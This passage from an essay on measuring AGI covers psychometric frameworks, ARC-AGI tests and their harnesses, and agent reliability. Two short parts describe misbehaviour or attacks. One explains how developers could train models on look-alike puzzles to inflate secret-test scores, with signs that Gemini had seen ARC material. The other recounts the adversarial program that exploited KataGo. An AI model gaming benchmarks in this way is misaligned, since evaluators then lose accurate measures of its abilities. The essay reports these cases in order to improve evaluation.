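| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

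GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Visual and auditory processing contributed 10 of those points, and the parts of working memory that involve images contributed another 2, so 12 of the 30 came from giving the system the ability to process images and sound. Those 12 points are a real increase in breadth, but they are quite different from the 7 points gained in reasoning.

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, although the questions in this part are easy for people. They include summarizing the end of a story the user shared the day before and formatting a balance sheet according to a rule explained earlier in the week. Neither model earned any of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, which is why both scored only 4 for retrieval.

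Developers partly get around the memory problem by letting a model read a very long text at once or search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive and stop working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience, and that searching a database is no substitute for learning. Burnell and colleagues instead judge what a system can do regardless of how it does it, and they count its built-in tools as part of the system. An assistant that saved good notes and used them reliably might therefore do well on their memory tests even if its underlying model learned nothing. I expect notes to work for remembering an address but not for a skill that takes months of practice, so memory tests should include both.

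The top of the scale is also hard to interpret. "Well-educated adult" suggests someone with a degree, but many graduates would score below 100%, which requires mastery of all ten areas, including calculus and keeping a musical beat. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, but they give no scores from a sample of people, so readers can't tell whether a typical graduate would get 95% or 75%. Without that figure, it is hard to say how far a score of 57% is below human level.

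They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and mathematics raises GPT-5's score to 66%, while doubling the weight of the three memory abilities lowers it to 50%. The definition is a list of tasks that people assess by hand, not a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two honest graders might disagree by several points.

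In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still featured the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. Several newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so its score of 57% doesn't show how close current systems are to AGI, and the memory gap may have changed.

### Comparison with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework addresses the missing human scores by comparing a system with the whole distribution of human results. It covers ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

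Burnell and colleagues' list differs from the CHC-based one in ways that affect the result. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but speed counts as much as mathematics in the AGI score. They treat attention, learning and metacognition as separate faculties, and their generation category includes controlling a body, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude.

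The protocol begins with a broad set of tasks. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, and the set should vary in format and in difficulty for people. The examiners keep the tasks private, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. The human scores come from a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, who work under the same conditions as the system.

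Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of their ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. They expect a system above the median on all ten to do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that.

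Being above the median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. Human abilities are correlated, which makes it more common. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, about one person in eleven would manage it. So a system can fail this standard and still have a profile that is ordinary for a person. A score near zero on one faculty beside excellent scores on the rest would be unusual in a healthy person, and a percentile profile makes that pattern easy to see.

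Burnell and colleagues published profiles of hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. In March 2026 they announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties where tests were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April, and the organizers planned to announce the results on June 1. No one seems to have published a profile of a real system under the framework since. The framework is a good plan for measuring breadth, but it provides no evidence about GPT-6 Astra or any other model until someone publishes such a profile.

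### The trouble with averages

Suppose a system scores 90% on each of nine abilities and zero on a tenth. Its ordinary average is still 81%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero.

The two averages reflect different assumptions about how abilities work together. An ordinary average lets extra skill in mathematics make up for missing memory, point for point, which is reasonable when a person can choose which of a system's abilities to use. Multiplying the scores suits work that needs every ability at once, such as running a long project, where a worker who forgets each day's decisions will fail however well they reason. Hendrycks and colleagues add their ten scores together, although they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits multiplication better. They warn that the total could therefore mislead and recommend publishing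 the whole profile of scores.

The geometric mean can mislead too, because it is very sensitive near zero. If the weakest ability in the example improves from zero to 1%, the geometric mean jumps from zero to 57%, while the ordinary average rises by only a tenth of a point. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero by this measure, because each has at least one ability at zero. A single point for memory storage would raise GPT-5's score from zero to 49%, wrongly suggesting that it had moved halfway to AGI when it could still barely remember anything.

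Majumdar's alternative is to report the level that a system reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. For the ten abilities, that level is 90% if one failure is allowed and zero if none is. The result depends entirely on how many failures are allowed, but the method makes that choice explicit.

To judge a claim that human-level AI has arrived, I think it is better to set a minimum score for each ability in advance than to combine the scores. The examiners then have to measure each ability accurately. If a system meets all ten minimums but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the system will fail at least one test about 40% of the time. To bring that below 5%, the examiners have to cut each test's error rate to about 0.5% by using more questions, repeated runs, or retests after narrow failures. They should agree on the retest rule beforehand, since a company will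 want retests only for the abilities its system failed.

### Whether models have general intelligence in the psychologists' sense

Testing ten abilities separately would be less necessary if a high score on one reliably predicted high scores on the others. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a common factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores. Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker. He collected published results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

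He then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for 90% of the variation, which suggests that language models have a stronger general factor than people do.

Much of the difference comes from how models are developed. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so their scores rise together over time. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the figure fell to 77%. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac had put it at about 66%. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies work to improve their models' scores on the same well-known benchmarks. People who take an intelligence test are not successive versions of one another and were not designed to score well on it.

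The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the share of variation that the common factor accounted for, from 92% among seven models (March 2023 to March 2024) to 77% among seven later ones (April to September 2024). He attributes this to specialization, as companies stopped following the same recipe of larger models and more data. That may be right, but the samples are tiny, and rising scores could also explain the drop. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and as models approach full marks on a test, the remaining differences between them depend more on chance. The share was lower still among even later models, at 64%, but that figure comes from only four models on four benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor.

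He also reports that once he removes the common factor, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as a sign that models trade one ability against another. I doubt the average shows this. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so each model's leftover scores must sum to nearly zero. With five benchmarks, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern among the pairs is more interesting, because competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and arithmetic with programming.

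Even a very strong common factor would be little evidence of breadth. It shows that a model that beats others on one benchmark tends to beat them on another. If every model scores zero for storing memories, memory scores don't vary, so the common factor can be just as strong despite this shared weakness. None of Krakauer's five main benchmarks tests long-term memory, vision or social understanding.

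Human tests may also measure different things in machines than in people. A person who repeats a list of ten digits has to hold them in mind, but a language model still has the list in its input when it answers, so full marks may reflect different abilities. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a preprint, starts from the hypothesis that CHC-style scores will correlate little with what language models can do, because the models work so differently from brains.

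The CHC model is still useful as a checklist, because it is a carefully researched list of things people can do. But examiners can't assume that the correlations it is based on also hold in machines, so they have to test every ability on the list.

### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones, a business administration researcher in Mexico, shows how much the choice of definition matters by testing one claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim is that current generative AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He wrote it himself to represent a common argument and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

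| Type of definition | What counts | His verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Beating people on a set of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough and the results hold |
| Economic work | Doing people's jobs at or above their level, at lower cost | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| *Levels of AGI* | Position on scales of depth and breadth | "Emerging", so not yet |
| Psychometric profile | Matching an educated adult across all abilities | No, largely because of memory |
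| Learning efficiency | Acquiring skill on unfamiliar tasks | No, given scores in 2025 |
| Refusal to choose a definition | Nothing | No verdict |

The disagreement comes mainly from the phrase "well-educated adult". It probably makes people picture someone with a full set of abilities, including remembering yesterday's conversation. But the claim only requires a system to beat that adult on many tasks, which the claimant can choose. So the claim sounds as if it meets the psychometric standard when its evidence meets only the task-performance one.

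Aguilera Briones also rated each type of definition as low, partial or high on five qualities: whether it can be turned into a test, requires breadth, is clear about autonomy, specifies a comparison group, and keeps the same meaning over time. He rated task performance low on four of the five. The psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions did best, with three high ratings each. He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring alone, and he says nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. His ratings may also be out of date, particularly on learning efficiency, where ARC Prize has since credited GPT-6 Astra with meaningful progress. The main point doesn't depend on his ratings, though, because anyone can confirm that a system could beat an educated adult on many tasks and still score zero on one ability.

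Defenders of the claim can reply that the stricter definitions demand too much. If a system already does most of what an educated adult gets paid to do, requiring it to remember things the way a person does may seem pedantic. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but he describes it as an argument for a different definition and says its supporters should make that argument openly. I agree, and I think the reply supports a claim about economic value better than one about general intelligence. Breadth distinguishes AGI from a collection of very good specialized systems, so a definition that lets the claimant leave out whatever the system can't do is no longer a definition of general intelligence.

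Such an argument could be settled if the company made a testable claim, for example that its system scores above the median of a representative sample of adults in each of the ten faculties, on private tasks, with the same tools and time limits as the people. A clear, repeatable score below the median in one faculty would refute that claim, even if the system were superhuman in the other nine. The system could still be worth a great deal of money.

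## Testing a system on unfamiliar tasks

Even if examiners keep every question private, a test may mostly measure practice, because the system's developers may have trained it on thousands of similar questions. People regularly cope with things nobody prepared them for, such as a new employer's software or a board game with half its rules missing, and a system that matches them must do the same. To test this, examiners need tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

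### Why skill is weak evidence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or by supplying training data that covers something close to every situation the system will face. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited examples of a video game, it could play that game very well and still be useless at any other.

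Skill at a task is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program. A strong chess player must have learned the game, using abilities that would also have helped them learn accounting or Portuguese. A chess program needn't have any such abilities. Chollet concluded that we should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, on tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. The tasks need to be new to the developers too because a programmer who knows a puzzle can solve it and store the solution in the program, which can then give the right answer without working it out.

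### The quantities in Chollet's measure

Chollet turned this idea into a formula. Leaving out some detail, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of:

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* here means built-in knowledge, not probabilities, and is measured as the share of a task's solution that the system already contains before it starts to learn. *Experience* is the relevant information the system receives while learning. A fact counts twice if the system fails to absorb it and has to see it again. *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that the system still has to work out, given what it started with and the simplest program that would do perfectly in training. If that program would also pass the final test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for skill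 at the task.

In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 1.1. The first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2, and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1), or 0.5. They perform equally well, but by this measure the first is four times as intelligent on that task.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that does a given job. Legg and Hutter's formula is impossible to compute for the same reason. Chollet meant his formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. Examiners can choose tasks that need only knowledge everyone has, which keeps priors roughly equal, and then compare how much experience each test-taker needs.

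*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as questions and answers, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. That seems right, since a doctor who learned slowly for thirty years and now recognizes rare diseases at a glance has an ability that Chollet's formula barely counts. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. Whichever definition is used, an AGI claim needs evidence of both knowledge and efficient learning, because a system can know a great deal and still fail when the task changes.

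### Building a test that nobody can practice for

Chollet built his own test from 1,000 colored-grid puzzles and later renamed it ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees about three examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret. To keep solvers' built-in knowledge equal, he relied only on what psychologists call *core knowledge*, the things very young children understand, such as that a hidden object still exists, how to count a few items, and what "inside" means. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things.

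Examiners also have to try the tasks on people, because otherwise a machine's low score might only mean that the tasks are obscure. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI test, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

Keeping test puzzles secret stops a system from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't prevent practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper on its newest test, describes how a developer could do this. The developer has a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them and check the solutions automatically. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that worked and repeats the process, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The secret puzzles end up so close to ones the model has practiced that it hardly has to adapt.

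In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) found a sign that at least one model had seen a lot of ARC material. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's color code. They couldn't tell whether this kind of exposure was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

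ARC Prize addressed this by making the secret tasks in its next test different in kind from the public ones. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) preferred to draw unfamiliar tasks from real work, partly because researchers have so often been wrong about which puzzles require intelligence. He proposed training a system only on material from before the paper that introduced Bitcoin, giving it the research that paper drew on, and seeing whether it could produce something equivalent. Outsiders can't retrain a company's model this way, but they can apply the same principle by writing new tasks after its training has ended.

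### How the grid puzzles wore out

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that until 2024 the best programs solved no more than about 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Bigger language models hardly improved on this, but *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, did. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 76%, and over 85% with much more computation, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*.

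ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. At its launch, two of the models listed in eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* scored 0.0% and 1.3%. According to ARC Prize, by the end of the year Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system from the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers, had reached 54%. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90% on both tests in July 2026. Chollet and his colleagues think models have become better at reasoning and have also, in effect, practiced for the tests. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed to the higher scores.

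A system can get a respectable score without being anything like general. CompressARC, an entry in the 2025 contest, is a neural network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers. For each puzzle, it starts blank, trains on that puzzle alone for about twenty minutes, and gives one answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. By Chollet's formula, it is a very efficient learner, but over an extremely narrow range of tasks.

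### Games without instructions

In each game of ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The test has 25 public games and 110 secret ones. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, to show that public scores are not evidence of a system's ability. To keep the games distinct, the test's designers compared the programs that solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. The designers also had software press keys at random, up to a million times,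 to check that luck alone could not get a player past the introductory level.

ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. So the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two in ten people finished each one, although for many games six or more did. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions players took. When the median falls between two players, ARC Prize uses the higher number, which makes the baseline slightly easier to beat.

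A system's score for a level is the square of the ratio between the human baseline and the number of actions the system took. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more, and credit for beating the baseline is capped. This scoring penalizes systems that finish a game by trying many actions. The winner of a 2025 preview contest used this kind of search, guided partly by a network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58%. The scoring also uses the number of actions as a rough proxy for experience in Chollet's formula.

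A system could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by finishing only some levels, but as efficiently as the baseline. The score is therefore not the percentage of games solved. ARC Prize has found that the leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so a system with this score more likely finished only some levels.

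The best score near launch was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and found that a model could complete a level without understanding the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did. It kept that theory on the second level, where clicking didn't do what it expected, and never recovered.

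GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and, by Alberto's account, was the first leading model that ARC Prize had verified as finishing a game. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own minimal setup. That is a very large gain in six months. The recordings make it more convincing, since they show Astra writing itself compact notes on each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented for the purpose. Earlier models often identified what a single action did but failed to infer the general rule.

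### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra at the same time, 99.9%. The model was the same, but the harness was different.

The Standard harness discards private reasoning, so a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between turns, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory its developer intended it to have.

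ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from a change of memory, not a change of model, so it doesn't show progress from one month to the next. The two scores also come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. In the 98.6% run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

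Before Astra came out, OpenAI complained, in discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, that the Standard harness mostly measures forgetting. It gave the example of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its record condensed. Astra's results support the complaint. It scored 96.7% even with no reasoning effort when it could keep its earlier work. On games it solved in both harnesses, it used about half as much text with the Provider Adapter, probably because it didn't have to work things out again.

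ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for fair comparison, and also because it thinks an AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down. Another reason is that it had seen how much a harness can help. A team at Duke University built one around three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on games the team had not seen. Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one of these games and stayed at 0% on another. A score raised this way partly reflects the intelligence of the people who designed the harness.

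That objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about how to play, and people also remember why they made their last move. The higher score is therefore probably the better guide to whether Astra can learn these games, though the lower one is better for comparing it with its rivals.

The choice of harness may also affect the comparison with people less than the gap between the scores suggests. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the secret ones. If that estimate is roughly right, Astra beat the average tester even with the Standard harness.

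Training on look-alike games is a more serious worry, because it would raise both scores. OpenAI had studied the public games closely by July, and ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't address whether the company trained the model on similar ones. If it did, Astra needed few actions partly because it started with more relevant knowledge, and it would get less credit under Chollet's formula.

A system that is efficient in its actions can still be expensive to run. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 secret games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

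### Why a failure can prove more than a pass

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One skill that ordinary people can pick up in ten minutes but a system can't learn is enough to show that the system doesn't meet this definition. No number of successes can prove that it does, because there are always other skills it might fail to learn. This is why one failure changed the odds far more than one pass did in the earlier worked example.

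A failure is such strong evidence only if the test is fair. If a harness makes a system forget so much that even a generally intelligent one would fail half the time, while a narrower one would fail 95% of the time, a failure divides the odds of general intelligence by only about two, compared with 14 in the earlier example. The fairest way to treat a disputed failure is to accept the developer's correction and see whether the system still fails. In OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, still just below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

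Astra's pass leaves many more questions unanswered. The games are closed and deterministic, meaning each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most take a person only a few minutes. A system could get full marks without understanding people. It also wouldn't need to remember anything the next day, and its inability to do that was GPT-5's most striking weakness.

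It is also unclear how far success at the games predicts success elsewhere. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had established this for his original puzzles, and he called his hopes for a system that could solve them "highly speculative". ARC Prize has argued that the mistakes models make in ARC-AGI-3 resemble those that AI agents make on unfamiliar websites and office software. The claim is plausible, but a resemblance would be weaker evidence than a measured correlation between scores on the games and performance on those websites and software.

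Even so, the pass was not trivial. Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even in games it solved, and Astra proved this wrong. *ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the test as matching human efficiency, on average, across secret games the system has not seen before. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did that on the 55 games ARC Prize used. ARC Prize had said at launch that such a result would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it credited Astra with progress but declined to call the result proof of AGI.

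The most useful follow-up would be to test Astra on new games written after its training ended. ARC Prize sends the current 55 games to companies' servers whenever it tests their models, so there is some risk of a leak. Similar results on new games would largely remove that concern. If the new games also differed in kind from the old ones, the results would help show whether Astra had learned a general method or how to solve one style of puzzle.

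On October 28, an EconoTimes report (2026) still gave the two September figures. A newer model can hardly improve on 99.9%, so further gains can show up only with the Standard harness.

In March, ARC Prize planned to release a new version of ARC-AGI each year, up to a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). In July, Alberto wrote that work on ARC-AGI-4 had begun. ARC Prize's September post on Astra gave no release date and described only questions ARC Prize was considering, including how to test whether AI can improve itself and whether it can innovate without a set goal.

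Tests of AI research or original discovery would be odd successors. Chollet said in 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Regular people don't find it easy to improve an AI system or make original discoveries, so a machine could fail such a test and still be as capable as most of them. If ARC Prize chose such a test because its designers could no longer find easy tasks that defeat AI, that failure would be better evidence of AGI than Astra's 99.9%. An obvious kind of task for them to try first is a game that lasts several days and requires players to remember what they learned days earlier.

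## Testing reliability and long stretches of real work

People do most of their work repeatedly, and some of it takes days. A bookkeeper, for example, has to get the accounts right month after month. A system that matches people must therefore be reliable when it repeats a task and able to complete long ones. Benchmark scores are often poor evidence of either ability, because many come from a single attempt at each of a set of short tasks.

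### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a system completes a task on 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. It is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but its chance of succeeding in all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%. At 99% per attempt, that chance rises to 92%. Researchers write "pass@k" for the chance of at least one success in k attempts and "pass^k" for the chance of success in all k. A system that succeeds half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%.

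Pass@k is a fair measure when someone can easily recognize a good result. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let a system try eight times and keep a proof that works. A company that lets a system issue refunds needs pass^k, because the money will have gone out before anyone finds the mistakes.

An average score doesn't show whether a system fails the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably. Two systems could both score 90% on a hundred tasks, one by always completing the same 90 and the other by having a 90% chance of completing each task on any attempt. If both attempt all the tasks eight times, the first completes 90 of them in every round, while the second completes only about 43 of them in every round. The first is also easier to employ, since a manager who knows which ten tasks it fails can give those to a person.

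Real systems fall between the two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The most thorough study of the problem so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task they selected from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. From GAIA, they used the 165 questions in the validation set, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers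 had found errors in the remaining 24.

The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because a system that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the accuracy. Five runs per task are also rather few. A system with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, instead of the near-zero score it would get with many more runs.

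Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low in every model they tested, including the newest, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They also calculated a score that combines consistency, robustness and how well a model predicts its own success. Over 24 months of rising accuracy, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They used only one harness per benchmark, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the finding is a good reason not to infer reliability from rising average accuracy.

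Rabanser and colleagues point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic work, and that two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. They accept that a system that never fails is perfectly consistent, which is why some people expect inconsistency to disappear as models improve.

Inconsistency matters more in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and a worker gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is only 37%. People rarely work without mistakes, but they notice when a total looks wrong and go back to fix it. A worker who catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes finishes the same job correctly 90% of the time. A test of long work therefore has to let a system make mistakes and recover from them, since a worker with a modest error rate who checks carefully can do better than a more accurate one who never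 checks.

### How many runs are enough

A company may report that its system did a job 300 times without failing. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three* for this calculation. After n independent runs with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

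The runs have to be independent and representative of the job. If the company ran one invoice through the system 300 times, it has learned how reliably the system handles that invoice, but very little about how it handles others. Running 300 different invoices, drawn at random from the firm's records, would support a claim about the firm's invoices in general.

Mistakes in scoring matter more as systems get better. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs in which AI agents operated websites or desktop programs and the benchmark's software recorded a failure. They judged 23 of those verdicts, about 15%, to be wrong. In 16 cases the scoring program rejected an acceptable result, and in seven the task was broken. One task required an agent to display the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data. With a sample this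 size, the true share of wrong verdicts could be from 10% to 22%. The study covered only recorded failures, so the researchers could not estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

Suppose a system never fails but the scoring program wrongly rejects one run in 50. The system will appear to be 98% reliable, and extra runs won't correct that. People can correct it by checking the recorded failures by hand, which is quick when there are few. They should also check a sample of the successes, since a scoring program can wrongly accept failed runs.

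### What people get wrong

A claim of human-level ability doesn't require perfection, so evaluators need to compare the system's failure rate with that of people doing the same work. If trained clerks make a mistake on 2% of invoices, a system needs to process about 150 without a mistake to show that it is at least as reliable. If the clerks' error rate is 0.1%, it needs to process about 3,000.

Few benchmarks report how consistent people are across repeated attempts. People get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, according to Rabanser and colleagues, but this is their accuracy on one attempt. It doesn't show whether the same person would get the same question right five times. Examiners can't simply ask people five times, because they will remember their first answer. It would be better to write several versions of each task, or to give each task to several people and compare the spread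 of their results with the system's.

Good workers also tend to know when a task is beyond them. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Average confidence was closer to the actual success rate in recent models than in older ones. On GAIA, however, recent models were not noticeably better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. If a model is 70% confident about every answer and right 70% of the time, its average confidence matches its success rate exactly, but nobody can use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

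Two agents can fail equally often but do different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, and the other sometimes deletes documents permanently. The researchers exclude safety from their combined score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% would get an excellent average.

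### Rewording, altering and attacking the task

Repeating an identical task is the easiest test of robustness. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times as a hurried person might write it, with typos, abbreviations and fragments, while keeping the meaning. Some models coped well, and others lost much of their accuracy, especially on GAIA. A misread instruction may lead a model to an entirely different search on GAIA, whereas on τ-bench it can lead to only a few possible actions.

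Most models did well when the researchers changed the format of dates, renamed data fields or made software tools fail. The tool-failure test was fairly mild, though. The researchers interrupted 20% of tool calls, but by their published procedure, nearly 90% of those recovered within three tries, so only about 2% of all calls failed for good. A model that does well on this test might still do badly when a website is down all afternoon.

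Nobody chose these changes to make the system fail. An adversarial test is much harsher because someone searches for the inputs on which the system does worst. In the best-known example, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program in 2022 to attack KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacker won nearly all its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it. It had found a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged, and the error was later traced to large ring-shaped groups of stones. A strong amateur then learned the method and used it to beat KataGo himself.

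A 2024 follow-up study tested several defenses, including training the program on the attacks and using a different type of neural network. Some worked against the original attack, but none withstood new attackers trained against them. Passing a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Examiners should let the attackers study the defended system and try again.

KataGo is still good at Go, but its record shows that a system can win an enormous number of games against ordinary opponents and still have a weakness that a decent human player would not have. People can be fooled too, so a general AI need not resist every attack. A fair test would put similar effort into fooling the system and fooling people who do the same job, then compare how often each fails and how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so good results on their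 measures don't show whether a system resists them as well as people do.

### Measuring work by how long it takes people

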